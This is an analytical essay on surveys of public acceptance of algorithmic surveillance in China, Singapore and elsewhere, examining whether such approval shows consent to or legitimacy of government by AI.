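# Public acceptance of algorithmic surveillance and what it shows about consent to government by AI

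## The systems people are asked about and the question their answers raise

Algorithmic oversight is the continuous collection and automated analysis of data about people, by a state or on its behalf, in order to watch, score, reward or punish them. Examples include police camera networks, facial recognition software and China's social credit system. In surveys in many countries, large shares of people approve of such systems, above all in China. In early 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users, and 80 percent approved of social credit, according to *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Other researchers have since asked about the Chinese leadership indirectly, so that no respondent had to state a view of it, and measured support fell by more than 20 percentage points.

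One result concerns a policy and the other concerns the country's rulers, so nobody can simply subtract the second from the first. But they do show that a favourable answer can have more than one explanation. The respondent may agree with the policy, may have got used to something she cannot change, or may worry about what happens to people who say no. Which explanation holds matters for political theory because governments are passing some of their work to AI, and anyone who wants them to pass on much more can cite such surveys as a sign that the public consents.

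### Social credit in practice

The Chinese social credit system is a set of national blacklists and local schemes that record, reward and punish the conduct of firms and citizens. The national project dates from the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2014. By 2018, 43 city governments were running pilots, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI (MERICS counted 42). Most pilots were platforms that government offices used to share data. They made little use of advanced algorithms and did not track people in real time.

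The main instruments are redlists, which bring rewards to people and firms that authorities consider trustworthy, and blacklists, which bring penalties to offenders. SCCEI mentions restricted access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs and loans, as well as public shaming on billboards. A listing by one office can count against someone in another. For example, Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, explains that if the food regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted food, this can affect an application to run a securities business. The ban on buying air tickets, the penalty foreign readers know best, is much narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies essentially only to people whom courts have listed for refusing to comply with a valid judgment.

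China has no national score for its citizens. The MERICS analyst Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, traces the idea to city experiments in the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and for online comments, Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in online games, and Rongcheng penalised littering and jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these schemes, and in 2019 the central authorities said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Rongcheng revised its scheme in 2021 so that residents had to apply to join and could only benefit from it. Brussee compares the surviving schemes, which have few users, to airline loyalty programmes.

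Some local schemes reached much further. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city of one million people, which they call Meritown. Under its 2019 regulation, every adult starts with 1,000 points, and the city adds points under 124 rules for good behaviour and deducts them under 265 rules for bad. The data come from bodies such as the traffic police and banks, and from neighbourhood committee staff, who report things like how residents dispose of their rubbish. The points place each person on one of eight levels, with discounts on heating at the top and police monitoring at the bottom. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, which can cancel out the 50 deducted for abusing a family member.

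Most of Meritown's scheme duplicated the legal system, since two thirds of the acts it penalised were already offences under existing law. The rest is more troubling. A quarter of the 71 severe offences, which lower a person's level at once, are political, and two thirds of the political ones involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. At least ten local governments have written rules against petitioners or protesters into their schemes. But Liu and Rona-Tas count only 19 cities, out of about 330, with a system that combines behavioural data with rewards and punishments. Meritown also kept adding deductions during the pandemic, such as ten points for not wearing a mask, which suggests that the central government's 2019 limits took time to reach every city, if they did.

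All this makes "social credit" awkward to ask about in a survey. A respondent may be thinking of the court blacklist, a city points scheme, or Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the technology group Alibaba that gives users benefits such as deposit-free rentals.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Beijing tried to bring order to this patchwork with a guideline of 23 measures, issued by the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025), the state planning agency admitted at the time that regulation was inconsistent and that offices shared too little information. A blog post by the legal scholar Backer, *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), gives the full text with a rough translation. Under the guideline, local governments may still rate individuals, but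 they may use the ratings only as a reference when giving rewards and may not include private information in them. Any measure that takes away rights or adds duties needs a basis in law or regulation.

Other parts of the guideline widen the system. Offices are to share credit data by default. New blacklists cover the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and people on them can lose access to public funds, tax breaks and civil service jobs. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) observed that the rules still did not amount to a universal score for people and companies.

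In 2026 the authorities mostly worked on how names get on and off the lists. Rules on "credit repair", the procedure by which an offender clears a record, took effect on 1 April. According to the law firm CMS, they divide the blacklisting of companies into three grades. The most serious stays public for one to three years, the middle grade for three months to a year, and the lightest usually never becomes public. After repair, the entry remains and its status changes from "not repaired" to "repaired", according to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报).

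A blacklist from the national finance regulator followed on 1 October 2026, for offences such as obtaining a loan by fraud or a licence by bribery. The regulator must warn people before listing them and let them object, and they can apply for early removal after a year (赵, 2026, *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, a Chinese press report).

Firms are more likely than citizens to eventually get a single grade. In spring 2026 the State Council published a plan for unified rules on evaluating companies, which Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents as a way to help small businesses borrow. CMS expects the plan to lead eventually to a unified rating of firms. The government published a draft national social credit law in November 2022, but it was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

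The system of 2026 has more procedure and less scoring than the one Kostka asked about in 2018, so approval from that year does not automatically carry over. The written safeguards also depend on who enforces them, and Daum points out in *Untrustworthy* that China lacks free media to expose abuses and independent courts to check the police.

### Cameras in China and Singapore

Camera surveillance in China is separate from social credit, although foreign commentary often merges the two. Chinese police run large video networks, including Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes, which extends coverage to the countryside. Facial recognition software finds a face in the footage, converts it into a string of numbers, and compares that string with stored ones, such as those of wanted people. If the match is close enough, it alerts an officer. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* judged that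 the country's domestic security platforms had advanced quickly and under far fewer limits than social credit. Brussee argues that a state that already has covert tools for suppressing particular dissidents has little need to score the whole population.

National regulations that took effect in 2025 forbid cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. They also restrict facial recognition in public places to what public security requires, which leaves the police a lot of discretion.

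Singapore is a useful comparison because it is a small, rich city-state with regular elections, strict laws and one party that has governed since 1959. In August 2021 it had more than 90,000 police cameras on a little over 700 square kilometres, and its government planned to have at least 200,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Singapore to double police cameras to more than 200,000 over next decade* (2021). Vecchia's *Dense CCTV network helps police solve 5,000 cases* reports that police credit the cameras with helping to solve 5,000 cases since 2012, and that offences such as harassment and car theft have fallen 70 percent compared with 2015. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. In searches for missing people, software also combines footage with data on a person's habits to predict where they may go.

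The cameras operate alongside an extensive digital government. Residents use a single state-run digital identity, Singpass, to deal with public offices and many private companies, and they can confirm who they are with a face scan. Few people could easily do without Singpass, which matters for judging whether using a system shows agreement with it.

Singapore's police answer worries about a police state by saying that the cameras film only public spaces and that officers who misuse footage face severe punishment. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, made a different argument in parliament in 2021 when he said critics overlook that "most people want to live in an environment, which is safe and secure". Many defences of surveillance similarly argue from what the public wants to what the state may do. Most people do want to be safe, but that does not mean they have agreed to any particular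 way of making them safe.

### How far AI takes part in government

No country is yet an AI-administered state, meaning one in which AI systems make or carry out most administrative decisions. In every country, people still hold the offices that make law and are accountable for it.

Governments do use software for particular jobs. In Australia between 2015 and 2019, an automated scheme later known as Robodebt compared tax and welfare records and raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income. The government eventually accepted that the method was unlawful and repaid the money. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced 70 "AI employees" built on a language model from the company DeepSeek. They help with tasks such as drafting and checking documents, under the supervision of human officials. Albania went furthest in name in September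 2025, when its prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, though he kept responsibility for it himself.

Social credit is a weak example of government by algorithm, though many people abroad imagine it that way. Brussee describes it as barely digitalised, and it works mainly through officials who enter names on lists. Backer, commenting on the 2025 guideline, asks whether generative AI might in time take over some of the wide discretion that Chinese administrators now have. People who approve of these systems in surveys are therefore mostly judging tools that human officials use. Their answers don't show whether they would also approve of a state in which the tools made most of the decisions.

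### From a survey answer to a right to rule

A lot of confusion in this debate comes from using the word "acceptance" for several different things. Suppose a landlord puts a camera in the hallway of a block of flats and sends the tenants a form asking whether they accept it, and one tenant ticks "yes".

From here on, acceptance means only a favourable answer to a question about a system, like that tick, whatever the reason for it. Consent is permission that someone gives voluntarily, with adequate information and a real chance to refuse, and it changes what another party may do. If the tenant knows what the camera records and who sees the footage, and could say no without risk to her lease, her yes may give the landlord a permission he did not have before. Legitimacy concerns the right to rule and has two senses. A government has descriptive legitimacy when people believe it has that right,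 much as the tenants might believe that the landlord is entitled to decide about the hallway. It has normative legitimacy when it actually has the right, whatever people believe. All the tenants could believe in the landlord's authority and be wrong if the building belongs to someone else.

To get from the survey answer to normative legitimacy, one has to pass through a chain of claims, each of which needs its own support:

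1. People gave a favourable answer.
2. The answer was sincere.
3. The attitude behind it was informed and free.
4. The attitude amounts to consent.
5. The consent makes the state's rule legitimate.

The tenant's answer doesn't show her sincere attitude if she ticked "yes" because the landlord reads the forms and her lease is up for renewal. Misrepresenting one's private preferences in public because of social or political pressure is called preference falsification. Measured support for China's leaders falls when people are questioned indirectly, which is a reason to take the problem seriously.

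A sincere attitude may still rest on ignorance or a lack of alternatives. The tenant might honestly like the camera while believing that the landlord deletes the film every night, when he passes it to her employer. Or every other block in town might have a camera too, and she has stopped thinking of a hallway without one as an option.

Even an informed and free attitude is not permission. Approval is an opinion, while consent is an act that permits someone else to do something. I can think my neighbour's plan to repaint my fence is excellent without having told him to go ahead. Answering an anonymous questionnaire looks more like approving than consenting. The systems also differ in how much room they leave for refusal. After 2021, Rongcheng's scheme took only people who applied to it, whereas nobody applies to be filmed by a street camera or put on the courts' blacklist.

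The blacklist also shows that some exercises of power may be legitimate without the consent of the person subject to them. A debtor who defies a court order has not agreed to be listed, yet few people would say that a court may enforce its judgments only against debtors who agree. The legitimacy may come from something else, such as a fair procedure. Consent to one exercise of power also does not make others legitimate. A tenant who permits a hallway camera gives the landlord no authority over the rest of the tenant's life, and someone who consents to one system of surveillance has not consented to a government.

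If any link in the chain fails, the survey is no longer evidence that the state has the right to rule. That does not prove the state lacks the right, because a respondent who answers out of fear might have approved anyway, and a state might have the right to rule even if its surveys are uninformative. Claims about descriptive legitimacy need less of the chain because they concern what people believe. Sincere answers are enough, provided the question was about the government's right to rule and not merely its cameras.

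## Acceptance of state surveillance in China, Singapore and other countries

The first claim in the chain, that people gave a favourable answer, is the easiest to check. Researchers have asked many thousands of people in dozens of countries about surveillance by their governments, and many approve of it. How many approve depends heavily on the kind of surveillance, whom it targets and what it is for.

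### What a government should have the right to do

The widest comparison comes from the World Values Survey (2023), an international research programme that began in 1981. In its seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022, its teams questioned more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies, mostly in face-to-face interviews. Three of the questions concerned surveillance, and Fu (2021), in *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries*, lists them. Interviewers asked whether the government should or should not have the right to:

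- film people in public places
- read everyone's e-mail and other online communication
- gather information on residents who do not know about it

Respondents could answer that it definitely should, probably should, probably should not or definitely should not. The table shows the percentage who chose each favourable answer.

| Type of surveillance | Country and year | Definitely should | Probably should | Total in favour |
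|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cameras | China, 2018 | 43 | 39 | 82 |
| Public cameras | Pakistan, 2018 | 57 | 17 | 74 |
| Public cameras | Singapore, 2019–20 | 27 | 39 | 66 |
| Public cameras | United States, 2017 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Public cameras | Japan, 2019 | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| E-mail and internet | China, 2018 | 23 | 38 | 61 |
| E-mail and internet | Singapore, 2019–20 | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Covert collection | Singapore, 2019–20 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
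| Covert collection | Germany, 2017–18 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

These are shares of everyone interviewed, without the weights that researchers normally apply to make a sample match the population. Weighting probably changes little. For example, 22 percent of the American sample said "definitely" to cameras, and *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel 2021) quotes 23 percent from the survey's online results. It also quotes 35 percent for the United Kingdom and 26 percent for Germany, so Germans were slightly more likely than Americans to be sure that the government should be allowed to film public places.

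People in Singapore accept state surveillance less than the country's reputation suggests. Two thirds accept public cameras, the same share as in the United States in the World Values Survey, but only about a quarter accept the monitoring of e-mail. Covert collection of information was the least accepted, with 76 percent against it in the World Values Survey's Singapore sample of 2,012 people. Opposition was higher in Germany, where 86 percent were against it in the same survey and 62 percent chose "definitely should not".

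Support was 40 points lower for e-mail monitoring than for cameras in Singapore, and 21 points lower in China. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent of the Singaporeans and 21 percent of the Chinese approved of the cameras but did not approve of the e-mail monitoring. In China, where an authoritarian government monitors e-mail, 38 percent told World Values Survey interviewers that the government should not have the right to do so.

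Whether a country is a democracy does not reliably predict whether its people accept state surveillance. In the World Values Survey, 77 percent of respondents in Taiwan, a democracy, accepted public cameras, a share closer to mainland China's than to Singapore's. Pakistani respondents were more likely than Chinese respondents to say "definitely". Acceptance in Japan was well below Taiwan's, although 9 percent of Japanese respondents said they did not know. In Czechia, only 39 percent were in favour when the survey was carried out there in 2022.

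Fu compared average support for surveillance in 49 countries and found that it was higher where the economy had grown faster and lower where the country was more democratic. Economic growth accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries, and democracy for about 10 percent. Fu argues that respondents were probably not hiding their views on a large scale, because support in repressive countries would then have been much higher and the link with democracy much stronger.

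This is a fair reason to doubt that fear explains all of the Chinese result, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody knows how high support in repressive countries would be if everyone there felt safe answering honestly. Fear might also inflate reported support in a few countries without showing up much in a plot of 49 countries.

Jin, Guo and Lu (2024), in *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries*, did a more elaborate analysis of the same data, covering 75,721 respondents. They used a multi-level model, which separates differences between people in one country from differences between countries. The distinction matters because countries with high trust in government might accept more surveillance even if, within each country, trusting people were no more accepting than their neighbours. They examined support for cameras and internet monitoring, and considered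 cultural, institutional and informational explanations, which are roughly people's values, their political institutions and the information that reaches them. All three could influence the same person. She may accept cameras because she values order, because her government works well, or because she has only seen favourable reports about them, though only the first two seem like reasons she would give herself.

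The data are now four to nine years old, and opinion can change considerably in that time, as it did in American cities that bought licence-plate readers and later gave them up. The survey's organisers planned an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026.

Asking what the government should have the right to do comes closer to measuring legitimacy than asking whether people like cameras. But even a respondent who answers "definitely" is giving an opinion about the rules, which is less than consenting to them.

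### Facial recognition in four countries

The World Values Survey questions don't mention algorithms. In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition, which does depend on algorithms.

The researchers found respondents by "river sampling", which means advertising a survey to whoever is using certain apps and websites. More than 100 apps took part, including shopping, photo-sharing and messaging apps. Users could earn a small reward, such as a voucher or extra features in the app, and did not know the topic before they agreed. The researchers set quotas for age (18 to 65) and gender and, in China, also for region, so that each sample resembled the country's internet users. They then weighted the answers to correct small mismatches. They left out the 8 percent who had never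 heard of facial recognition, which left 6,099 respondents.

The main question was "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?", with five possible answers from strong opposition to strong acceptance. The table gives the results in percent, along with answers to some more specific questions.

| Answer | China | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
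| Accept facial recognition in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Neither accept nor oppose | 25 | 28 | 28 | 31 |
| Oppose | 9 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Accept private use | 71 | 50 | 52 | 33 |
| Accept government use | 51 | 42 | 37 | 38 |
| Accept it if the central government manages it | 60 | 47 | 35 | 37 |
| Accept it if private companies manage it | 17 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| See more benefits than risks | 68 | 54 | 51 | 53 |
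| Support government surveillance in general | 52 | 47 | 38 | 40 |

The survey's row on government use is more relevant to algorithmic oversight than the first row, which is the one usually cited. People also use facial recognition to unlock phones and pay for groceries, and more than 78 percent of the Chinese respondents had come across it on smartphones. When the question was about government use, acceptance in China dropped from two thirds to 51 percent, and the gap between China and the United Kingdom shrank from 17 points to 9.

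The answers about who should manage the technology are harder to interpret. In China, 60 percent accepted facial recognition managed by the central government, but 51 percent accepted government use. Respondents in China, the United Kingdom and Germany were much less accepting of management by private companies than by the central government, and Americans were slightly less accepting. Yet about half or more in each country liked partnerships between the state and companies. Private companies are involved in nearly all state surveillance technology, so Kostka and colleagues suspect that people know little about how these systems come about.

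Some respondents also misunderstood what facial recognition is. A fifth of the Germans said they had seen it in streets and railway stations, although at the time only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it out. They had presumably seen ordinary cameras, so an unknown number of the answers about facial recognition are really about cameras.

People who fill in questionnaires inside apps in return for vouchers may like technology more than their neighbours do, and people without internet access are missing from the samples. This affects the comparison between countries less than the percentages themselves, because the bias probably runs in the same direction everywhere. Kostka and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that cautious respondents in China gave false answers, despite the promise of anonymity.

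Small decisions by researchers also affect the numbers. According to *Facial Recognition* (2020), an earlier paper on the four-country survey, 34 percent of Germans and 31 percent of Americans supported government surveillance, 6 and 7 points less than in the table above. The figure for China was 52 percent in both papers. The later paper excluded people who had not heard of facial recognition, which may explain part of the difference.

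### How purpose and wording change the answer

A survey that asks only whether people are for or against a technology misses the conditions they attach to it. The polling company Ipsos offered a middle option when it interviewed about 19,000 adults online in 26 countries in May and June 2019 for the World Economic Forum. According to Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, about two thirds thought governments should use AI and facial recognition only within limits, 19 percent thought governments should use them as much as needed, and 16 percent wanted a total ban. Someone in the middle group could easily answer "somewhat accept" in a survey like Kostka's, and a reader of that result would not know that this acceptance depended on limits.

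In a 2019 survey of 6,100 Chinese citizens that Kostka and colleagues cite, 83 percent wanted more control over their data, and 75 percent wanted the option of using traditional identification instead of a face scan. Both shares are larger than the share of Chinese respondents who accepted facial recognition in the four-country survey that year. The samples differ, but if both results are roughly right, many people in China accept facial recognition and would also like to be able to refuse it.

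Acceptance varies with who uses the technology. In a 2019 British poll of 4,109 adults, also cited by Kostka and colleagues, 49 percent supported police use of facial recognition with appropriate safeguards, while 67 percent opposed its use in schools and 61 percent opposed it on public transport. In an American poll they cite, 56 percent trusted the police to use it responsibly, but only 36 percent trusted private companies and 18 percent trusted advertisers. Trust in the police was about 60 percent among white Americans and 43 percent among Black Americans.

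People are also more willing to accept surveillance of others than of themselves. In 2015, 57 percent of Americans found it unacceptable for the government to monitor the communications of American citizens, but around half thought it acceptable to monitor citizens of other countries, according to the Pew Research Center (2017). Even when sincere, this kind of approval is not evidence of consent, because the people who approve are not the people under surveillance.

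Singapore gives a good example of how much the purpose counts. During the lockdown of 2020, which the government called the "circuit breaker", researchers questioned more than 1,500 Singaporeans about measures against COVID-19. The results are in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Singaporeans support some surveillance in fight against COVID-19*:

- 87 percent agreed with strict surveillance of people who needed to be in quarantine.
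- 59 percent agreed with a compulsory contact tracing app as a condition for entering public places.
- 58 percent agreed with using cameras to monitor people's movements.
- 49 percent agreed with tracking people's phone data without their consent.

In World Values Survey interviews that ended in March 2020, 22 percent of Singaporeans accepted covert collection of information. In a later survey, nearly half accepted phone tracking without consent. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the 27-point difference is rough, but it is hard to explain without the pandemic. By the later survey, people had a specific danger in mind and a reason to think that the measure would end when the danger did.

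In the school's figures, as in the American ones, many more people supported surveillance of people in quarantine than of everyone. Respondents also preferred the compulsory app to the phone tracking by ten points. Neither leaves people much choice, but someone who has to install an app at least knows it is there. Respondents could not take into account that the police could also use data from TraceTogether, the national tracing programme, in criminal investigations, because the government disclosed this only later.

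### Weighing benefits against exposure

These patterns fit an idea called the privacy calculus, which goes back to work by Laufer and Wolfe in 1977. According to this idea, people give up personal information if the benefits they expect seem larger than the risks, though they may have only a rough sense of both.

People differ in how readily they make such trades. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, cites Alan Westin, who sorted Americans into three groups in the 1990s. He classed 25 percent as "privacy fundamentalists", who regard privacy as a right to protect whatever they must give up for it, 18 percent as unconcerned, and 57 percent as "pragmatists", who decide case by case. If most people are pragmatists, their answers should change with the benefits and risks in each case, as they do in the surveys above.

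Kostka and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a regression, which estimates how each factor is related to acceptance when the other factors stay the same. They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of a more accepting answer are twice as high in one group as in another, and a ratio of 1 means that the odds are equal.

Respondents who thought facial recognition was more reliable than other ways of identifying people had 1.8 to 2.7 times the odds of accepting it, depending on the country. For the belief that it improves security, the odds ratio was 3.0 in Germany, 2.3 in the United States and 2.0 in the United Kingdom. The paper gives 1.0 for China, which would mean no association, but it also describes the effect as positive in all four countries. Perceived convenience was associated with greater acceptance in every country except Germany. People who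 expected privacy violations or more discrimination were less accepting in all four countries.

Respondents' demographic characteristics mattered less than their beliefs. Age had a tiny effect, and only in the United Kingdom and the United States. Ethnic minority status had no significant effect in any country sampled. High earners were more accepting in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, but in Germany their odds of acceptance were 41 percent lower than those of people on low incomes.

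Trust in government affects how large the risk of surveillance looks. Someone who expects the police to use footage only to catch thieves may have much less to fear from a camera than someone who expects them to use it against protesters. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), a follow-up study that used both interviews and a survey, found that people were more willing to accept facial recognition in public spaces when they trusted government institutions and had an affinity for technology. Awareness of past surveillance in their country also shaped their views, but privacy concerns had the most influence in all four countries.

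Reported trust in government differs widely between these countries. In the earlier paper on the 2019 survey, 7 percent of Chinese respondents had little or no trust in governmental institutions, compared with 37 percent in Germany, 40 percent in the United States and 48 percent in the United Kingdom. In China, 13 percent of respondents believed that their government had used domestic surveillance negatively in the past, compared with 54 percent in the United States. In a nine-country survey described in ChinaFile's *Keep Smiling!*, 2.8 percent of Chinese respondents called national security laws highly intrusive on personal privacy, the lowest share of any country, and about 65 percent called them not very intrusive or not intrusive at all. People who see little risk in surveillance need only a modest benefit to accept it.

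In Singapore too, the Institute of Policy Studies' analysis of the World Values Survey found that people were more supportive of government surveillance if they had more confidence in state institutions or believed the country to be free of corruption. According to The Business Times' *Singaporeans have high level of confidence in government but politically uninterested* (2021), 82 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the government. Of the 12 other societies compared, only mainland China had a higher share, at 95 percent. In the pandemic survey, about 80 percent were at least somewhat satisfied with how the government was handling COVID-19. The researchers thought that this perceived success made people willing to give the government more powers, especially if doing so would let them return to normal life.

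This is good evidence that acceptance is often a considered judgement. People give different answers about cameras, e-mail and covert collection, whereas they would give much the same answer to each if they simply deferred to the state or said yes out of habit. The distinctions they draw are also sensible. They object more to surveillance that reaches into private life or happens without their knowledge, and they want to know who will hold the data and whether there are limits. They accept more in an emergency, and their opinions about a technology match their beliefs about whether it works and whether those in charge can be trusted. People can make these judgements without knowing how a face-matching algorithm works, just as patients can reasonably decide on an operation without being surgeons.

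Chinese respondents also distinguish between kinds of surveillance. They are less favourable to e-mail monitoring than to cameras, and less favourable to government use of facial recognition than to private use, such as on their own phones. Someone who wanted only to please the authorities would have had no reason to rate government use lower. The high acceptance reported in China may therefore have partly ordinary causes. Many people there know the technology as a convenient way to pay, want protection from crime and fraud, and believe that the central government is on their side.

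### The people who say no

High average acceptance makes it easy to overlook the people who disagree. Kostka calls them "digital doubters" and counts them using the same firm's surveys on social credit (2018), facial recognition (2019) and contact tracing apps (2020). "Strong doubters" somewhat or strongly oppose a technology. The wider group of doubters also includes people who neither accept nor oppose it, because Chinese respondents with doubts may prefer to give a neutral answer.

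In China, 9 percent were strong doubters about facial recognition, but only 2 percent each about social credit and contact tracing apps. On the wider definition, the shares were 34, 21 and 19 percent. In Germany, 32 percent were strong doubters about facial recognition and 27 percent about the country's tracing app, even though its designers had made many changes to protect privacy. In the United States, 26 percent were strong doubters about facial recognition and 22 percent about tracing apps. In the United Kingdom, where Kostka has data only on facial recognition, the share was 23 percent.

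The share of Chinese internet users with reservations about facial recognition depends heavily on what neutral answers mean. It is a third if neutral respondents are mostly silent doubters, but fewer than one in ten if they mostly have no opinion. Kostka's reason for counting them among those with reservations is plausible, but she also applies it to Germany, where a neutral answer is less likely to hide opposition and where including them brings the total to 63 percent. The wider definition is therefore better for comparing technologies within China than for comparing China with Germany.

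Doubters seem to weigh the same things as everyone else but reach the opposite conclusion. They differ most consistently in not believing in the benefits. In China, the best predictor of strong doubt about social credit was the belief that it is useless for making companies obey regulations, with an odds ratio of about 9. Strong doubters were also more likely to find the system unfair and to have no confidence in the government. For facial recognition, doubters in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were less likely to believe that it improves security. Privacy worries were associated with doubt in all of these countries except China.

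Kostka's figures don't show how many people reject every such system, because different people answered each of the three surveys. The Ipsos survey comes closer to measuring this, and 16 percent of its respondents wanted no government use of AI and facial recognition at all. That share reached 24 percent in Germany and 23 percent in Great Britain, but was only 9 percent in South Korea and 6 percent in Peru. People with less education were more likely to want a ban (19 percent) than people with a university education (12 percent), so support for a ban is not limited to the well informed or the politically engaged. In the World Values Survey, 7 percent of respondents in China, 11 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Singapore said that the government definitely should not have the right to film public places.

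Seven percent of China's adults would be tens of millions of people. Some Chinese citizens who object have sued companies that improperly collected data on their faces. When the city of Suzhou promoted a "civility code" that would have scored residents' behaviour, public criticism made it drop the plan within days. Support for such systems can therefore be fragile, even where surveys find a lot of it.

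### What the correlations cannot prove

The evidence for the privacy calculus consists almost entirely of correlations from surveys that asked each person once. People who believe that facial recognition makes them safer are more likely to accept it, but the belief may not be the cause. Some people may have got used to the technology first and found reasons for it later, while others may dislike it on instinct and therefore doubt that it works. Both patterns would produce the same odds ratios as carefully weighing benefits against privacy risks.

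If some Chinese respondents were afraid to criticise the government, they would overstate both their trust in it and their acceptance of its cameras. The two answers would then be correlated, and a researcher could conclude that trust leads people to accept surveillance when fear had produced both answers. Researchers can't tell from the correlation whether either answer is sincere, and it may matter whether anyone else was listening to the interview. Chinese respondents do distinguish between kinds of surveillance, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a cautious person might also do this, for example by offering mild criticism where it seems safe and full support where it doesn't.

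Public acceptance can be misleading if the state influences what people believe about the benefits and risks of surveillance. In Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), Kostka says that many people in China hope surveillance technology will help against corruption, that government propaganda encourages this hope, and that the media do not mention the use of the same technology against citizens. Guo, in *Under watchful eyes*, finds that the Chinese government links surveillance with moral values, especially care, fairness and authority. A citizen who has heard only this side may reason sensibly from what she knows and still reach a judgement she would give up if she knew more. Kostka also thinks that resignation may contribute to acceptance, since many people feel helpless against government surveillance. Habit may contribute too, in Kostka's view, since 78 percent of the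 Chinese respondents had knowingly come into contact with facial recognition, compared with 45 percent of the Germans.

Respondents may also have understood the word "surveillance" differently. In Germany, people who expected facial recognition to bring more surveillance were more likely to accept it, while in China they were less likely to. Kostka suggests that some respondents may associate surveillance with public safety. If so, researchers cannot simply count surveillance as a risk, as they did in designing the study, and language may explain part of the difference between countries.

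Experiments can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to receive different information and then comparing the groups. Xu (2023) ran experiments with students in two regions of China, and checked the findings against a nationally representative survey and the events around the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to damage people's trust in one another and their view of the regime as legitimate, but both kinds deterred people from taking part in politics. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it is unintrusive. On this account, some people accept cameras and software without weighing the benefits and risks, because they hardly notice them, and may still change how they behave.

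## Approval of social credit in China and what people knew about it

If people accept cameras partly because they hardly notice them, their approval of other systems may also depend on how much they notice them. Social credit is the best case for examining this. In her 2018 survey, still the main source for the claim that the Chinese public likes social credit, Kostka asked people both what they knew about the schemes and whether they approved of them.

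### The survey of 2018

Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online between February and April 2018, and the sample resembled China's internet users aged 14 to 65 in age, gender and region. Eighty percent of respondents approved of social credit, including half of all respondents who approved strongly, while 19 percent neither approved nor disapproved and 1 percent disapproved. In her commentary for MERICS, Kostka concedes that the authoritarian setting may have raised the approval rate, but she thinks that so much strong approval points to real support.

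Approval was highest among people who were older, wealthier, better educated or urban. This surprised Kostka, because other research suggests that young, educated people in China's coastal cities lean towards liberal views. She argues that well-off city dwellers approve more because they benefit most from the schemes, for example through faster hotel check-in.

Few respondents knew about the government's own schemes. More than 80 percent used a commercial programme, most often Sesame Credit, but only 7 percent said they belonged to a local government pilot. Yet 43 percent lived in one of the 42 places that had a pilot, and just 11 percent of those residents knew it. About 38 percent of the whole sample therefore lived in a pilot area without realising. Even if everyone who withheld approval came from this group, which is unlikely, nearly half of the group would still have approved of social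 credit. Residents who knew about their pilot made up less than 5 percent of the sample, so perhaps a third of the 7 percent who said they belonged to one lived somewhere without a pilot.

There may have been little for residents to notice. Kostka takes the low awareness as a sign that few cities had developed their schemes as far as showcases like Rongcheng. Someone who had never defied a court or run a firm might have had no contact with the local scheme.

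Most respondents did know one app, Sesame Credit. In *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article for the German political foundation FES, Kostka describes how the app works like a game, showing a high score next to the scores of one's friends. It is voluntary and mostly gives rewards. When people who had the app said that they approved of "social credit systems", many were probably thinking of it, although quite a few did not know their score.

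Some respondents, however, believed that their friends and opinions could lower their scores. In the same survey, 17 percent said they had cut off online contacts because of social credit, and almost one in five had changed what they posted to protect their score. Only 1 percent of the sample disapproved of social credit, so nearly all of these people either approved of it or had no view either way.

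### A society short of trust

Respondents said they approved because people in China cannot rely on one another. According to Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019), another article by Kostka, 76 percent saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. There had been repeated food scandals, and many people had to deal with internet fraud and factories that ignored environmental rules. Households had also found it hard to borrow because China lacked a developed system of financial credit ratings. Respondents hoped social credit would expose dishonest firms, and 72 percent said a company's rating influenced what they bought.

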